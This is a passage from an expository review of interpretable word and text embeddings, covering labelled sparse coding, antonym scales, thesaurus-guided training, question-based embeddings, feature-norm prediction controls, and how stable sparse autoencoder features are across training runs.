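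This shows that the fastText vector for "carbon" combines several kinds of context. "Nitrogen", "atoms" and "aluminum" come from chemistry, "fossil" from writing about fuel, and "global", "greenhouse", "forestry" and "sink" from writing about the climate. Nobody supplied this information by hand, and a reader could not see it in the original 300 decimals.

The weights are harder to interpret than the words. Sparse coding chooses all the weights together, so "nitrogen", with a weight of 0.79, probably represents most of what chemical elements have in common. If the label set had contained an element with a vector closer to carbon's, "nitrogen" would have had a much smaller weight, although nothing about carbon or nitrogen would have changed. The 0.79 is therefore not the similarity between carbon and nitrogen, and it does not mean that 79 percent of carbon's meaning is nitrogen.

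The equation is informative only because "carbon" isn't a label word. If it were, the equation would express the remainder as "carbon" alone, since any other combination would increase the penalty or the error. Each of the 3,000 label words is expressed as itself in this way, so the equations for a tenth of the vocabulary are circular apart from their grammatical terms.

The grammatical names can mislead too. "Carbon" is a noun, yet its weight on the noun vector is negative. Among the other nouns in Templeton's random sample, "conflict" has 0.61 and "backers" has 0.4, but "reefs" and "tornado" are slightly negative. Step 3 probably explains this. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the average capitalised word is (1, 0) and the average noun is (0.8, 0.6). Removing the overlap with the first vector and rescaling to length 1 turns the second into (0, 1). A word at (0.9, −0.1) has an inner product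 of 0.66 with the average noun, but its weight on the new "noun" vector is −0.1. The "noun" coordinate measures only the part of the average noun vector that doesn't overlap with the earlier vectors.

Some terms in other equations seem to have no explanation. "Autistic" has a weight of −0.25 on "papal", and "tornado" has −0.097 on "opium". Murphy and colleagues did not allow negative weights, so their readers did not have to work out what subtracting one concept from another means.

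### What the names cost

At Templeton's main setting, $\alpha = 0.35$, a word's vector has about 20 nonzero entries. These vectors solve 20 percent of the standard word2vec analogies, compared with 88 percent for the fastText vectors Templeton made them from.

The drop has two causes, which Templeton separated by turning the sparse vectors back into dense ones. The rebuilt vectors solve 33 percent, so most of the loss comes from information that the short equations leave out. The rest comes from comparing words by their weights. Suppose one word's equation contains only "nitrogen" and another's only "oxygen", and the two label vectors have a cosine of 0.8. The rebuilt vectors also have a cosine of 0.8, but the sparse vectors have a cosine of zero because they share no coordinate.

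With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 127 nonzero entries per word, the second cause matters more. The rebuilt vectors solve 83 percent of the analogies, and the sparse ones solve 50 percent. The learned sparse codes of Faruqui and colleagues, whose coordinates have no names, solve 65 percent with 136 nonzero entries. Analogies are a harsh test because only the exact word counts as correct. Templeton's vectors did much better as input to simple text classifiers.

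### The coordinate named "shall"

One of those classifiers, which sorted film reviews into positive and negative, had a large positive weight on the coordinate named "shall". This seemed meaningless, so Templeton looked up the coordinate's top five words: "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby". These words have little to do with the future or obligation, which "shall" would suggest to most readers. Templeton concluded that the coordinate tracks a formal and somewhat archaic tone, which is rare in angry internet comments.

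The method guarantees only that the number is the weight of the "shall" vector in an equation. That vector reflects all the contexts in which "shall" occurs, presumably including statutes and contracts. If few other label words occur in such contexts, sparse coding will use "shall" to represent any word that occurs in them. The name correctly identifies the vector, but a reader still has to work out what the vector contributes.

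Templeton's annotators did better at word intrusion when they could see the labels, but this does not show that the labels were accurate. The label "shall" would probably help someone spot "beetle" as the odd word among "henceforth", "herein", "hereby" and "thereof", even though it would give them the wrong idea of the coordinate.

### Pairs of opposites

Psychologists have long used a questionnaire called the semantic differential, in which people place a concept on a scale between two opposites, such as hot and cold. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020), in *The POLAR Framework*, applied the idea to word vectors. For each pair of antonyms they subtracted one word's vector from the other's, which gives a direction such as "hot" minus "cold". If the rows of a matrix $D$ are these directions, the new coordinates $e$ of a word with vector $x$ are a solution of

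$$D^{\top} e = x, \qquad e = (D^{\top})^{+} x,$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudo-inverse. For GloVe they used 1,468 pairs, all from existing lists of antonyms.

This gives 1,468 unknowns for only 300 equations, so there are infinitely many solutions. The pseudo-inverse selects the one with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the weight over similar pairs. Suppose "hot–cold" and "warm–cool" had exactly the same direction and a word needed a total of 0.6 on it. Each pair would get 0.3, and deleting one would double the other's value. A word's position between hot and cold therefore depends on which other pairs are in the list. The calculation also becomes unreliable when the number of pairs is close to the number of original coordinates, and Mathew and colleagues omitted the region around 300 pairs from their plots.

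Naming the coordinates reduced accuracy much less here than in Templeton's method. With word2vec, analogy accuracy fell from 74.0 to 70.4 percent, and with GloVe from 75.1 to 72.7 percent. On SimLex-999, the GloVe version agreed better with human similarity ratings than the original did (a correlation of 0.455 against 0.374). One reason is that the method keeps a word's values on nearly all 1,468 scales, and a reader looks at the few largest.

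To test whether those few made sense, Mathew and colleagues took 100 words and showed three annotators ten scales for each, five of them the word's strongest and five from the weaker half. The annotators chose the five that best described the word. The scale they chose most often was among the word's five strongest in 87.6 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. Their top two were both among the strongest in 66.7 percent of cases, compared with 22 percent by chance. All five matched in 8.6 percent of cases. The annotators agreed with each other on only two or three scales per word, so there may be no correct set of five.

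Antonym pairs have a version of the "shall" problem too. One of the five strongest scales for "apple" is "company–loneliness". In this pair "company" means companionship, but in news text it usually means a business, so the scale fits "apple" because Apple is a business.

A two-ended scale can also confuse readers because they have to remember which end is positive. Mathew and colleagues discuss two articles that a classifier labelled "Christian" and "Atheist". Their text gives the Christian article a value of −0.15 on "criminal–pastor", which puts it nearer to "pastor". Their figure gives that value to the atheist article and 0.36 to the Christian one, which would put the Christian article nearer to "criminal".

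### Thesaurus headings

Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, built the names into the training. They extracted 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus, with headings such as GOVERNMENT, FOOD and WARFARE, and assigned each group to one coordinate of a 300-coordinate GloVe table. They then added a term to the GloVe objective:

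$$k \sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij}) \Big( \sum_{l:\, i \in F_l} g(w_{i,l}) + \sum_{l:\, j \in F_l} g(\tilde{w}_{j,l}) \Big).$$

Here $F_l$ is the group assigned to coordinate $l$, $w_{i,l}$ is the value of word $i$ on that coordinate, and $k = 0.1$ sets how strongly the penalty $g$ counts in training. The penalty shrinks as the value rises. For a word from the FOOD group, $g$ is about 3.7 when the word's value on the FOOD coordinate is −1, 0.5 when it is 0, and 0.09 when it is 1. Training therefore pushes the word upwards on that coordinate, but less strongly as its value rises.

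The extra term acts directly on only about 33,000 of the table's 90 million numbers, because the groups cover 16,242 words out of nearly 288,000. It affects other words indirectly, because they occur in contexts similar to those of the grouped words. "Guerrilla" and "mujahideen" are among the top words for WARFARE, although neither was in the group.

Five people took an intrusion test on every coordinate and averaged 71 percent, compared with 28 percent for ordinary GloVe. Analogy accuracy hardly changed (71.15 percent against 70.99). This is plausible because the GloVe objective depends on inner products, which stay the same when the space rotates, so training can line up a coordinate with a group of words without losing much else. Şenel and colleagues used a simpler method in which each new coordinate was a word's inner product with the average vector of a thesaurus group. These coordinates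 matched human categories about as well, but accuracy on analogies about meaning fell from 79 to 12 percent.

Şenel and colleagues also searched for coordinates that had gone wrong. The top words for TASTE include "classical", "artistic" and "connoisseur", but also "kraków", "warsaw" and "katarzyna". They point out that the thesaurus group contained "polish", in the sense of refinement, which has the same vector as "Polish" in a table that ignores capital letters. "Culture" probably caused a similar problem, because the list also contains "przeworsk", "cucuteni" and "plaquemine", which are names of archaeological cultures. Part of the coordinate measures closeness to Poland, even though the heading was fixed in advance and most of the group's words belong under it.

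### Yes/no questions

Since at least 2023, researchers have used questions to name the coordinates of text embeddings, which represent whole passages. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* by Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), a language model reads a passage and answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it mentions time. Each answer becomes a coordinate, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The researchers used these embeddings to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. GPT-4 wrote 674 candidate questions, and a selection procedure reduced them to as few as 29. Predictions based on those 29 answers for each ten-word stretch of a story had a correlation of 0.122 with one listener's brain recordings. An older method with 985 coordinates, each based on co-occurrence with one word, reached 0.118.

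A question is a more precise name than a single word such as "shall", but its accuracy depends on how well the language model answers it. Benara and colleagues tested several models on 54 sets of texts with known answers. The models did worst when asked whether a text was about mathematics research. The texts that weren't came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered "yes" for most of them. Their accuracy was close to 50 percent, about what guessing would give. A coordinate with this name would have measured whether a text contained numbers and formulas. Newer models would probably do better, but a user would still need to test them on texts that almost fit the question.

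The number for a question may also be only a prediction of a language model's answer, because collecting the actual answers can be too expensive. In *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated that having GPT-4o-mini answer 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million passages would cost $244,551. They instead trained small classifiers to predict the answers from an ordinary dense embedding, for about $41. The number under "Is the article about health?" is therefore a guess at what a language model would have answered, based on coordinates that nobody can read.

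These guesses matched the language model's answers 96 percent of the time. That figure may overstate how good the guesses were, since Sun and colleagues designed each question to get a "yes" from one small group of texts and a "no" from the others, so always guessing "no" would also be right most of the time. The embedding did well at measuring sentence similarity (its average correlation with human ratings was 77.6 out of 100, against 85.9 for the best dense model) but was much weaker at retrieving documents. Two sentences shared an average of 449 "yes" answers, so a person would have a lot to read to find out why they were similar, even though every coordinate had a name.

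Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, shorten this list by arranging the questions in four levels, from 213 general ones to 13,914 specific ones. A reader can replace a set of specific questions with the general question above them. This is accurate only if a "yes" to the specific question implies a "yes" to the general one. In an automatic check, this was true for more than two-thirds of the questions at most pairs of levels, so many replacements may still be wrong.

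Oda and colleagues also find a trade-off between the embedding's accuracy and how well its labels match human judgment. The classifiers output a probability, and the embedding performs best when anything above 0.3 counts as a "yes". But a threshold this low produces more "yes" answers where a person would answer "no". The researchers inspected only a sample of the questions and call for a fuller human evaluation.

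### Predicting feature norms

Other research leaves the embedding as it is and tries to name what it contains. It relies on feature norms, which are lists of properties that people attribute to words. In the McRae norms, people described 541 concrete nouns, for instance describing a raven as a bird, an animal and a scavenger. The Buchanan norms do the same for 4,436 words of several kinds. The Binder norms contain ratings from 0 to 6 for 534 words on 65 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to taste or brightness.

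Researchers train a model to predict these properties from word vectors and test it on words it has not seen. If the predictions are good, they usually conclude that the vectors contain the properties. *Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) disputes that conclusion. The study used BERT's token table and two common prediction methods, partial least squares regression and a small neural network. With suitable settings, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

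For the McRae and Buchanan norms, the score is F1@10. The program takes the ten properties with the highest predicted values. If $h$ of them are correct and the word has $n$ properties in the norms, the score is $2h/(10+n)$. A McRae word has 13.4 properties on average, so a score of 0.25 means that about three of the ten are correct. For the Binder norms, the score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings. These are the results for partial least squares regression:

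| What the model predicted | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real norms, from BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real norms, from the norms themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Randomly reassigned properties, from BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Random numbers, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Differences in word length, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

Comparing the first row with the fourth isn't enough to conclude that BERT contains a lot of information about ravens, as earlier studies would have. In the second row the input was the answer itself, and the McRae score was still only 0.27. The method has to pass 2,526 properties through 25 intermediate numbers, and 67 percent of the properties belong to only one word, so the training set has no example of such a property when its word is in the test set. Because the ceiling is so low, we can't infer much from a score of 0.25 about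 how much BERT contains, and the gap between 0.25 and 0.18 doesn't show that BERT represents the McRae properties better than the Buchanan ones.

In the third row, each word kept its number of properties but received random ones. The model still scored 0.10 on McRae. If all 2,526 properties had been equally likely, ten guesses would score less than 0.01. The random assignment therefore probably left some properties more common than others, and a model can raise its score by predicting the same common properties for every word. Herasimchyk and colleagues did not include a control that always gives the same answer, which would have shown whether this explains the score. The model scores more than twice as high on the real norms as on the shuffled ones, so BERT's vectors contain some relevant information, but less than the comparison with random numbers suggests.

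For the last row, Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced every Binder rating with the difference in length between the word and the name of the scale. The correlation was 0.71 in their table and 0.73 in their text, not significantly different from the 0.74 for real ratings. They attribute this to the large number of ties. Another reason is probably that the scales fall in a similar order for most words, so a model can get most of the ranking right without using the word's vector. For example, "temperature" ranks above "taste" for every word of up to seven letters. The differences are 8 and 2 for "sun", and 6 and 0 for "raven". The real ratings have the same problem if some scales get higher ratings than others for most words.

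In another test, Herasimchyk and colleagues gave every McRae word the wrong categories, so that a raven might be labelled a fruit, a musical instrument and a building. The overall score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23, which shows that it is insensitive to serious errors. Because the score averages over all of a word's properties, we can't tell from it whether the model could predict the false categories.

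A different measure separated real from random data much better. It compares each word's ten nearest neighbours in the predicted properties with its ten nearest in the norms. On Binder, the overlap was 56 percent for the real norms, 19 percent for shuffled ones and 30 percent for differences in word length. On Buchanan, it was 18 percent for the real norms and 2 percent for shuffled ones. Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude that the embedding and the norms agree about which words are similar, but that the predictions do not reveal individual properties. A model can predict that a robin has feathers because the vector for "robin" is close to the vector for "sparrow", even if nothing in the vector stands for feathers.

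### A control for names

"Shall", "company–loneliness", TASTE and the mathematics question all fail in the same way. The name loosely fits the highest-scoring items, but another name would fit them better. A valid naming claim therefore requires comparing the name with other names, on words that were not used to choose the name or train the model.

One way to do this is to ask people which words a name applies to, without showing them the embedding. For coordinate $j$ with value $v_j(w)$ and name $\ell$, let

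$$A_j(\ell) = P\big(v_j(w) > v_j(w') \,\big|\, \ell \text{ applies to } w \text{ but not to } w'\big).$$

A coordinate's name should score well above 0.5, the score of an uninformative coordinate, and above rival names, including those of other coordinates. For "shall", a tester could compare "expresses the future or an obligation" with "sounds formal or archaic". "Will" and "must" should score highly if the first description is right, and "hereby" if the second is. The words to which the name doesn't apply should include near misses, like the chemistry papers that Benara and colleagues' models misclassified as mathematics, because almost any name would do well against random words.

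Predictions of feature norms need a shuffled control as well. A researcher can reassign each property to random words while keeping the number of words that have it the same, retrain the model, and compare the real and shuffled scores for each property. A model gains nothing by giving every word the same answer when each property is scored across words, because that answer cannot rank one word above another. Exceptions help distinguish a property from general similarity. If a model correctly predicts that robins and sparrows fly but also predicts that penguins do, it has probably learned which words are similar to bird names.

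## Vectors short enough to read and stable across training runs

A word's vector may have hundreds of coordinates, so a person may be unable to interpret it even if each coordinate is coherent and well named. In *Sparser is better*, Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023) therefore define interpretability for the whole vector. They call a vector interpretable if a speaker of the language can make sense of its set of active (nonzero) coordinates, which they consider possible only if the set is small. They also want the vectors to stay the same across training runs.

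### The argument for about ten coordinates

Guillot and colleagues set a target of about ten active coordinates, based on two kinds of psychological experiment. In one, people list the properties of familiar things, as they did for the McRae norms. In the other, people try to hold items in short-term memory, and George Miller estimated in 1956 that they can hold seven, plus or minus two. Guillot and colleagues reason that a person who can hold all of a word's coordinates in working memory can combine them into a meaning.

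Neither kind of experiment measured how much people can read. Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué explain in *De l'interprétabilité des dimensions à l'interprétabilité du vecteur*, a French paper on the same experiments, that the figure of about ten properties comes from adding up all the annotators' answers. It therefore doesn't describe what one person has in mind. In memory experiments, people have to recall items they can no longer see, whereas a reader can keep a vector on the screen and start with its largest values. But if the coordinates have no names and a reader looks at the top four words for each, reading ten coordinates means making sense of 40 words.

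### How SPINE and SINr produce sparse vectors

Guillot and colleagues tested SPINE and SINr, which had done about equally well in intrusion tests. SPINE applies a sparse autoencoder to dense word vectors such as word2vec's. One penalty discourages poor reconstruction, another keeps the average activation low, and a third pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The third is necessary because an average of 0.05 could come from a sparse pattern, in which 5 words in 100 have a value of 1, or from a dense one, in which all 100 have a value of 0.05.

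SINr finds its communities without a neural network. It links words by how often they occur together, and a standard algorithm, the Louvain method, divides the linked words into closely connected groups. The value of word $w$ on the coordinate for community $i$ is

$$v_i(w) = \frac{\text{co-occurrences of } w \text{ with words in community } i}{\text{all co-occurrences of } w}.$$

If 60 of a word's 200 co-occurrences are with words in a community of herbs, the word gets 0.3 on that community's coordinate. Most values are zero because a word never occurs near the members of most communities.

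### Keeping only the strongest coordinates

Guillot and colleagues trained SINr and SPINE, with word2vec as a control, on the British National Corpus, which has about 100 million words, and on an 11-million-word part of the Open American National Corpus. SINr found 8,454 communities in the first and 4,460 in the second, and the researchers gave SPINE the same numbers of coordinates. About 95 percent of SPINE's values were zero, which still left roughly 420 active coordinates per word on the larger corpus.

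They then kept only the $k$ largest values in each vector and set the rest to zero, lowering $k$ from 250 to 10. For word2vec, which has negative values, they ranked values by absolute size. At each $k$, they compared the cosines between vectors with people's similarity ratings for three standard lists of word pairs.

All three methods kept roughly their original scores down to 50 coordinates. SINr's scores even rose, possibly because the cut removed weak, accidental associations. At ten coordinates, all three methods scored lower, and word2vec dropped the most. In the French paper, Guillot and colleagues concede that vectors this short do not look useful for downstream tasks. The experiment therefore supports using 50 coordinates more strongly than using the ten proposed on psychological grounds.

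In a second version, Guillot and colleagues changed every nonzero value to 1, so a reader would only need to know which coordinates are active. SPINE and SINr lost some accuracy, especially on the smaller corpus, and word2vec's scores collapsed. Binary vectors did best with 50 or 100 active coordinates. With more, weak associations count as much as strong ones. With only ten, the cosine between two words can take only eleven values, because it equals $s/10$ when they share $s$ active coordinates.

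Shortening a vector does not make it interpretable if its coordinates have no clear meaning. The weighted word2vec vectors did about as well on similarity after they were cut from 300 coordinates to 50, but their coordinates were still unreadable. For example, "insulin", "mint" and "oxygen" all have the same strongest coordinate, whose top words are "scalar", "tablespoon", "vesicular" and "dystrophy".

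SINr's three strongest coordinates for "mint" are much clearer than SPINE's. One is about cooking ("tbsp", "oregano", "diced", "dijon"), one about guitars ("Gibson", "gigged", "charvel", "Ibanez") and one about coins ("minted", "minting", "hoards", "coinages"). The guitar coordinate makes sense if "mint" describes an instrument's condition. SPINE has two food coordinates for "mint" and a third with the top words "dial", "screams", "vibration" and "spadefoot" (a kind of frog).

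Shortening a vector also changes what the reader is interpreting. The top ten of SPINE's 420 active coordinates accurately describe the ten-entry vector, but a model that uses the full vector also takes the other 410 or so as inputs.

### Ten training runs

An interpretation is of limited use if it holds for only one training run. A historian who finds a guitar coordinate for "mint" would want to find it again after retraining on the same texts. Guillot and colleagues trained each method ten times with the same data and settings and compared the similarity scores. These are the correlations with human ratings on the MEN list, with standard deviations (SD) across the ten runs:

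| Method | British corpus | SD | American corpus | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.72 | 0.002 | 0.43 | 0.002 |
| SPINE | 0.65 | 0.006 | 0.36 | 0.009 |
| SINr | 0.66 | 0.0006 | 0.39 | 0.0008 |

The scores hardly vary between runs, although Guillot and colleagues count even this much variation as a flaw. But steady scores do not show that the same coordinates recur, because rotation leaves cosines unchanged. Two runs could get identical scores even if no coordinate in one had a counterpart in the other. The lists also cover only a small part of the vocabulary.

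In later work, the same three researchers compared the runs more directly by calculating the share of each word's nearest neighbours that differed between two runs. This share was mostly above 80 percent for SPINE, between 38 and 50 percent for word2vec, and much lower for SINr. SPINE's similarity scores had stayed steady despite these large differences between runs. Some of the differences probably come from the word2vec tables that SPINE starts from.

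The word communities that serve as SINr's coordinates were similar across runs, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.96, where 1 means identical groupings. This is good evidence that the coordinates recur, but the measure gives high scores when there are many small groups. If the 8,454 communities were all the same size, two unrelated groupings of the British corpus's 58,687 words would still score at least 0.78.

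### Do different seeds give the same features?

The best evidence on whether coordinates recur comes from the sparse autoencoders that researchers train on the internal activity of language models, which are related to SPINE but larger. Each unit (often called a "feature" or "latent") has a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. A researcher can train two autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, and compare their decoder vectors by cosine similarity to check whether a unit in one has a counterpart in the other.

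Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the units of two autoencoders to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a unit as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both led to the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In autoencoders with 32,768 units trained on a layer of the small model Pythia 160M, 42 percent of the units were shared. In autoencoders with about 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the units in a run did not appear in any other run.

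Many of the unshared units were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well (scoring 0.865 out of 1). The unit paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

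Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. For two autoencoders with $n$ units each and decoder vectors $a_i$ and $b_j$, they measure consistency as

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert},$$

where $M$ is a one-to-one pairing of the units. They reached 0.80 on Pythia 160M with 16,384 units, after choosing the settings that gave the highest consistency. This is an average cosine and not a share of units, so it conflicts less with the 42 percent than it appears to. An average of 0.80 would also result if 70 percent of the units had perfect counterparts and the rest had partners with a cosine of 0.33.

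Song and colleagues found that units that are active more often recur more reliably across training runs. The average cosine was 0.96 for the most frequently active units and 0.51 for the rarest, so relying on a single run is especially risky for a researcher studying an uncommon topic.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each unit in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a unit whose decoder vector had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. This share averaged about 75 percent. Roughly half of the units recurred in at least 95 percent of the runs, and a tenth recurred in at most 5 percent. These figures are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because Gerasimov and colleagues did not require the encoder vectors to match. They also used a different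 model and fewer units, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller autoencoders overlap more.

The studies disagree about which design is the most stable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, with an older design that penalises the sum of all activations. At a similar sparsity, 81 percent of the older design's units were stable, against 52 percent for TopK, but the older design reconstructed less of the variance in the model's activity (83 against 89 percent). Paulo and Belrose also found the older design more stable. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent, and their version of the older design had many rarely active units that lowered its average.

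In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, more training reduced the share of unstable units until it levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The unstable units respond mostly to surface details such as word fragments, and removing them does little harm to the reconstruction. Individually they differ between runs, but as a group they span nearly the same region of the space each time, so they are not pure noise.

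Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Automatic descriptions of the autoencoders' units could still get high scores, but most of the units did not reappear in other training runs. Checking stability therefore reveals a problem that a readability score can miss.

Some of the instability may also be avoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new autoencoder from units that had recurred across many runs, and it reconstructed the activity almost as well as an ordinary one. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that fixing the inner product of each unit's encoder and decoder vectors at 1 during training improves consistency.

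### Features that split or absorb one another

Units can also divide up a concept in ways that mislead a reader. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such problems. In feature splitting, one concept breaks into several narrower ones, so that an autoencoder has units for algebra and geometry but none for mathematics. In feature absorption, a specific unit replaces a general one on some inputs. A unit for words that start with S might stay inactive on "short" because the unit for "short" already encodes the first letter.

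Jin and colleagues show that pressure towards sparsity can favour a single unit that combines two features over a separate unit for each. Suppose a general and a specific feature point in directions at right angles, and representing "short" takes activations of 3 and 4. Two separate units have a total activation of 7. A single unit pointing in the combined direction gives the same reconstruction with an activation of only $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$, so it incurs a smaller penalty on total activation. It also uses one active unit instead of two, which is an advantage under TopK because TopK limits the number of active units.

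The pressure that makes vectors short can also make them misleading. If a word table absorbed the bird feature into a penguin coordinate, the vector for "penguin" could have a zero on the bird coordinate. A reader would be wrong to infer from that zero that the vector does not represent penguins as birds.

To address these problems, Jin and colleagues added a penalty on pairs of units with similar directions, which encourages training to merge them. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 units, the penalty reduced both problems without making the reconstruction worse. Scores for automatic descriptions barely changed, which suggests such scores are not sensitive to absorption. The penalty could also merge concepts that are similar but distinct.

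Absorption is probably not the main reason that different seeds give different results. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training increases both absorption and the overlap between runs.

### Testing whether people can read a whole vector

Research on text embeddings has a measure of how much a person must read, which Sun and colleagues call cognitive load. For two texts with binary vectors $u$ and $v$, it is the inner product $u \cdot v$, the number of coordinates where both have a 1. The average of 449 shared "yes" answers in their question-based embedding is its cognitive load. *LDIR* (2025), which describes a text by its similarity to a set of anchor texts, reports a load of 14 with 500 coordinates, after converting the 25 largest values to 1 and the rest to 0.

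This test involves no human readers, and meaningless vectors can do well on it. Two random sets of 25 coordinates out of 500 share an average of $25 \times 25 / 500 = 1.25$, a much lower load than 14. Oda and colleagues extend the measure to clusters of texts by counting the questions answered "yes" for every text in the cluster. Adding an irrelevant text can only lower this number. *LDIR* acknowledges that the definition of interpretability for text embeddings is still an open question.

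Guillot and colleagues did not test their shortened vectors on human readers, and they name this as the next step. *SeeMantics* (Guillot, Béranger and Dugué, 2024) presents a word game for studying the interpretability of word vectors, but no published results appear to show whether people can make sense of whole SPINE or SINr vectors. The closest evidence is Mathew and colleagues' test with antonym scales, in which the five scales annotators chose for a word rarely matched the embedding's five strongest.

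Researchers could test this directly by showing a judge a hidden word's ten strongest coordinates, each represented by its top words, and asking the judge to pick the word from close alternatives such as "mint", "thyme", "basil" and "parsley". Repeating the test with 5, 20 and 50 coordinates would show whether people stop benefiting at about ten, as the argument from memory implies. Truncated word2vec vectors would be a suitable control because they are equally short but have incoherent coordinates.

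## Reading a classifier built on word vectors

Most people encounter word vectors only through the programs that use them, such as one that sorts complaints or flags reviews as fake. Readable vectors could save a lot of work for anyone who has to check what such a program decides and why, and Templeton thought interpretability would be most useful for this purpose.

Some programs don't need this kind of checking. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of sorting post by postal code. They argue that people need interpretability when a task is incomplete, meaning that whoever set it could not write down everything they wanted. They point out that nobody builds gender-biased word embeddings on purpose, but the bias was in the data and became apparent only later. A classifier that relies on such a pattern can score well on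 test data with the same pattern, but a person who can read the classifier might notice the problem. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, add that the outputs of systems in sensitive fields may need to be justified, perhaps in a legal setting.

### Templeton's two classifiers

Templeton built two classifiers on the word-labelled vectors. The first sorted film reviews from the website IMDB into positive and negative, using a collection of 50,000 passages with equal numbers of each. The second sorted questions from the TREC collection into six categories according to the answer they call for, such as a person, a place or a number. Both add up the vectors of all the words in a text and apply logistic regression, which assigns each coordinate a coefficient. If $x_j$ is the text's total on coordinate $j$ and $\beta_j$ is the coefficient,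 the probability $P$ of a category satisfies

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j.$$

The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when $P$ is one half. These are the accuracies for different input vectors, in percent:

| Input vectors | Film reviews | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Dense fastText | 85.35 | 84.2 |
| Learned sparse codes | 85.54 | 84.4 |
| Word-labelled codes, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 87.51 | 86.2 |
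| The same codes, turned back into dense vectors | 85.08 | 81.4 |
| Word-labelled codes, $\alpha = 0.35$ | 86.46 | 84.0 |
| The same codes, turned back into dense vectors | 83.00 | 75.8 |

The labelled vectors lost most of their accuracy on analogies, but here they do about as well as fastText or better. This may have little to do with the labels, because a classifier has 3,011 coefficients to adjust on the labelled vectors and only 300 on the dense ones. Since the rebuilt vectors are weighted sums of the sparse coordinates, a linear classifier on the sparse vectors can reproduce the output of any linear classifier on the rebuilt ones, but not the reverse. The number of coefficients can't be the whole explanation, however, because the learned codes also have 3,000 coordinates and barely beat fastText.

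The largest coefficients of the film classifier are easy to understand, including −157 for "dreadful", −153 for "horrible", +150 for "fabulous" and −140 for "dull". The first one Templeton could not immediately explain was the 24th largest, +74 for "shall", which turned out to track a formal tone.

The question classifier is harder to read. For questions that ask for a person, it has coefficients of +51 on "poet", +49 on "songwriter" and +48 on "identities". The +66 on "organizations" and +54 on "companies" make sense if the category includes groups of people. The largest coefficient by magnitude is −77 on "wonder". Templeton found that this coordinate represents words such as "how" and "why" but not "who". Questions with "how" or "why" seldom ask for a person, so the coefficient helps the classifier, but the reason isn't clear from the coordinate's name. Templeton thinks this use of "wonder"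 is probably noise. The list also has unexplained coefficients of +36 on "successive" and +35 on "cabinets".

Templeton calls the result "extremely interpretable", but the evidence is these lists of coefficients, with no score for how readable either classifier is. The word intrusion results are not a substitute, because they probably concern a different version of the vectors. Templeton used $\alpha = 0.35$ unless otherwise stated, and the film coefficients come from the version with $\alpha = 0.1$.

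Ranking coefficients by size can also mislead. Suppose one coordinate has a coefficient of −157 and its total typically differs by 0.01 between reviews, while another has a coefficient of 20 and its total typically differs by 0.2. The first typically changes the log-odds by 1.57 and the second by 4, so the second matters more. Templeton attributes the large coefficients to the small values of the coordinates, and a reader would need those values to judge which coefficients are important.

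### Two animal coordinates

Even with perfect labels, a coefficient can be impossible to interpret on its own. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates whose top words are all animals, so judges would easily find the intruder on both. Classifier A gives them weights of 5 and −4, and classifier B gives them weights of 1 and 0.

In the training texts, each animal word's two coordinates are equal. A word at (1, 1) adds $5 - 4 = 1$ to A's score and $1 + 0 = 1$ to B's. The two classifiers make identical predictions, so testing their accuracy on similar texts can't distinguish them. But someone reading A's weights would conclude that one kind of animal word counts strongly for the category and another kind strongly against it, while someone reading B's would conclude that the second coordinate is irrelevant.

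The difference matters when a new word has unequal values. A word at (1, 0.5) raises A's score by $5 - 2 = 3$ and B's by 1. The training texts contain no evidence about which is right.

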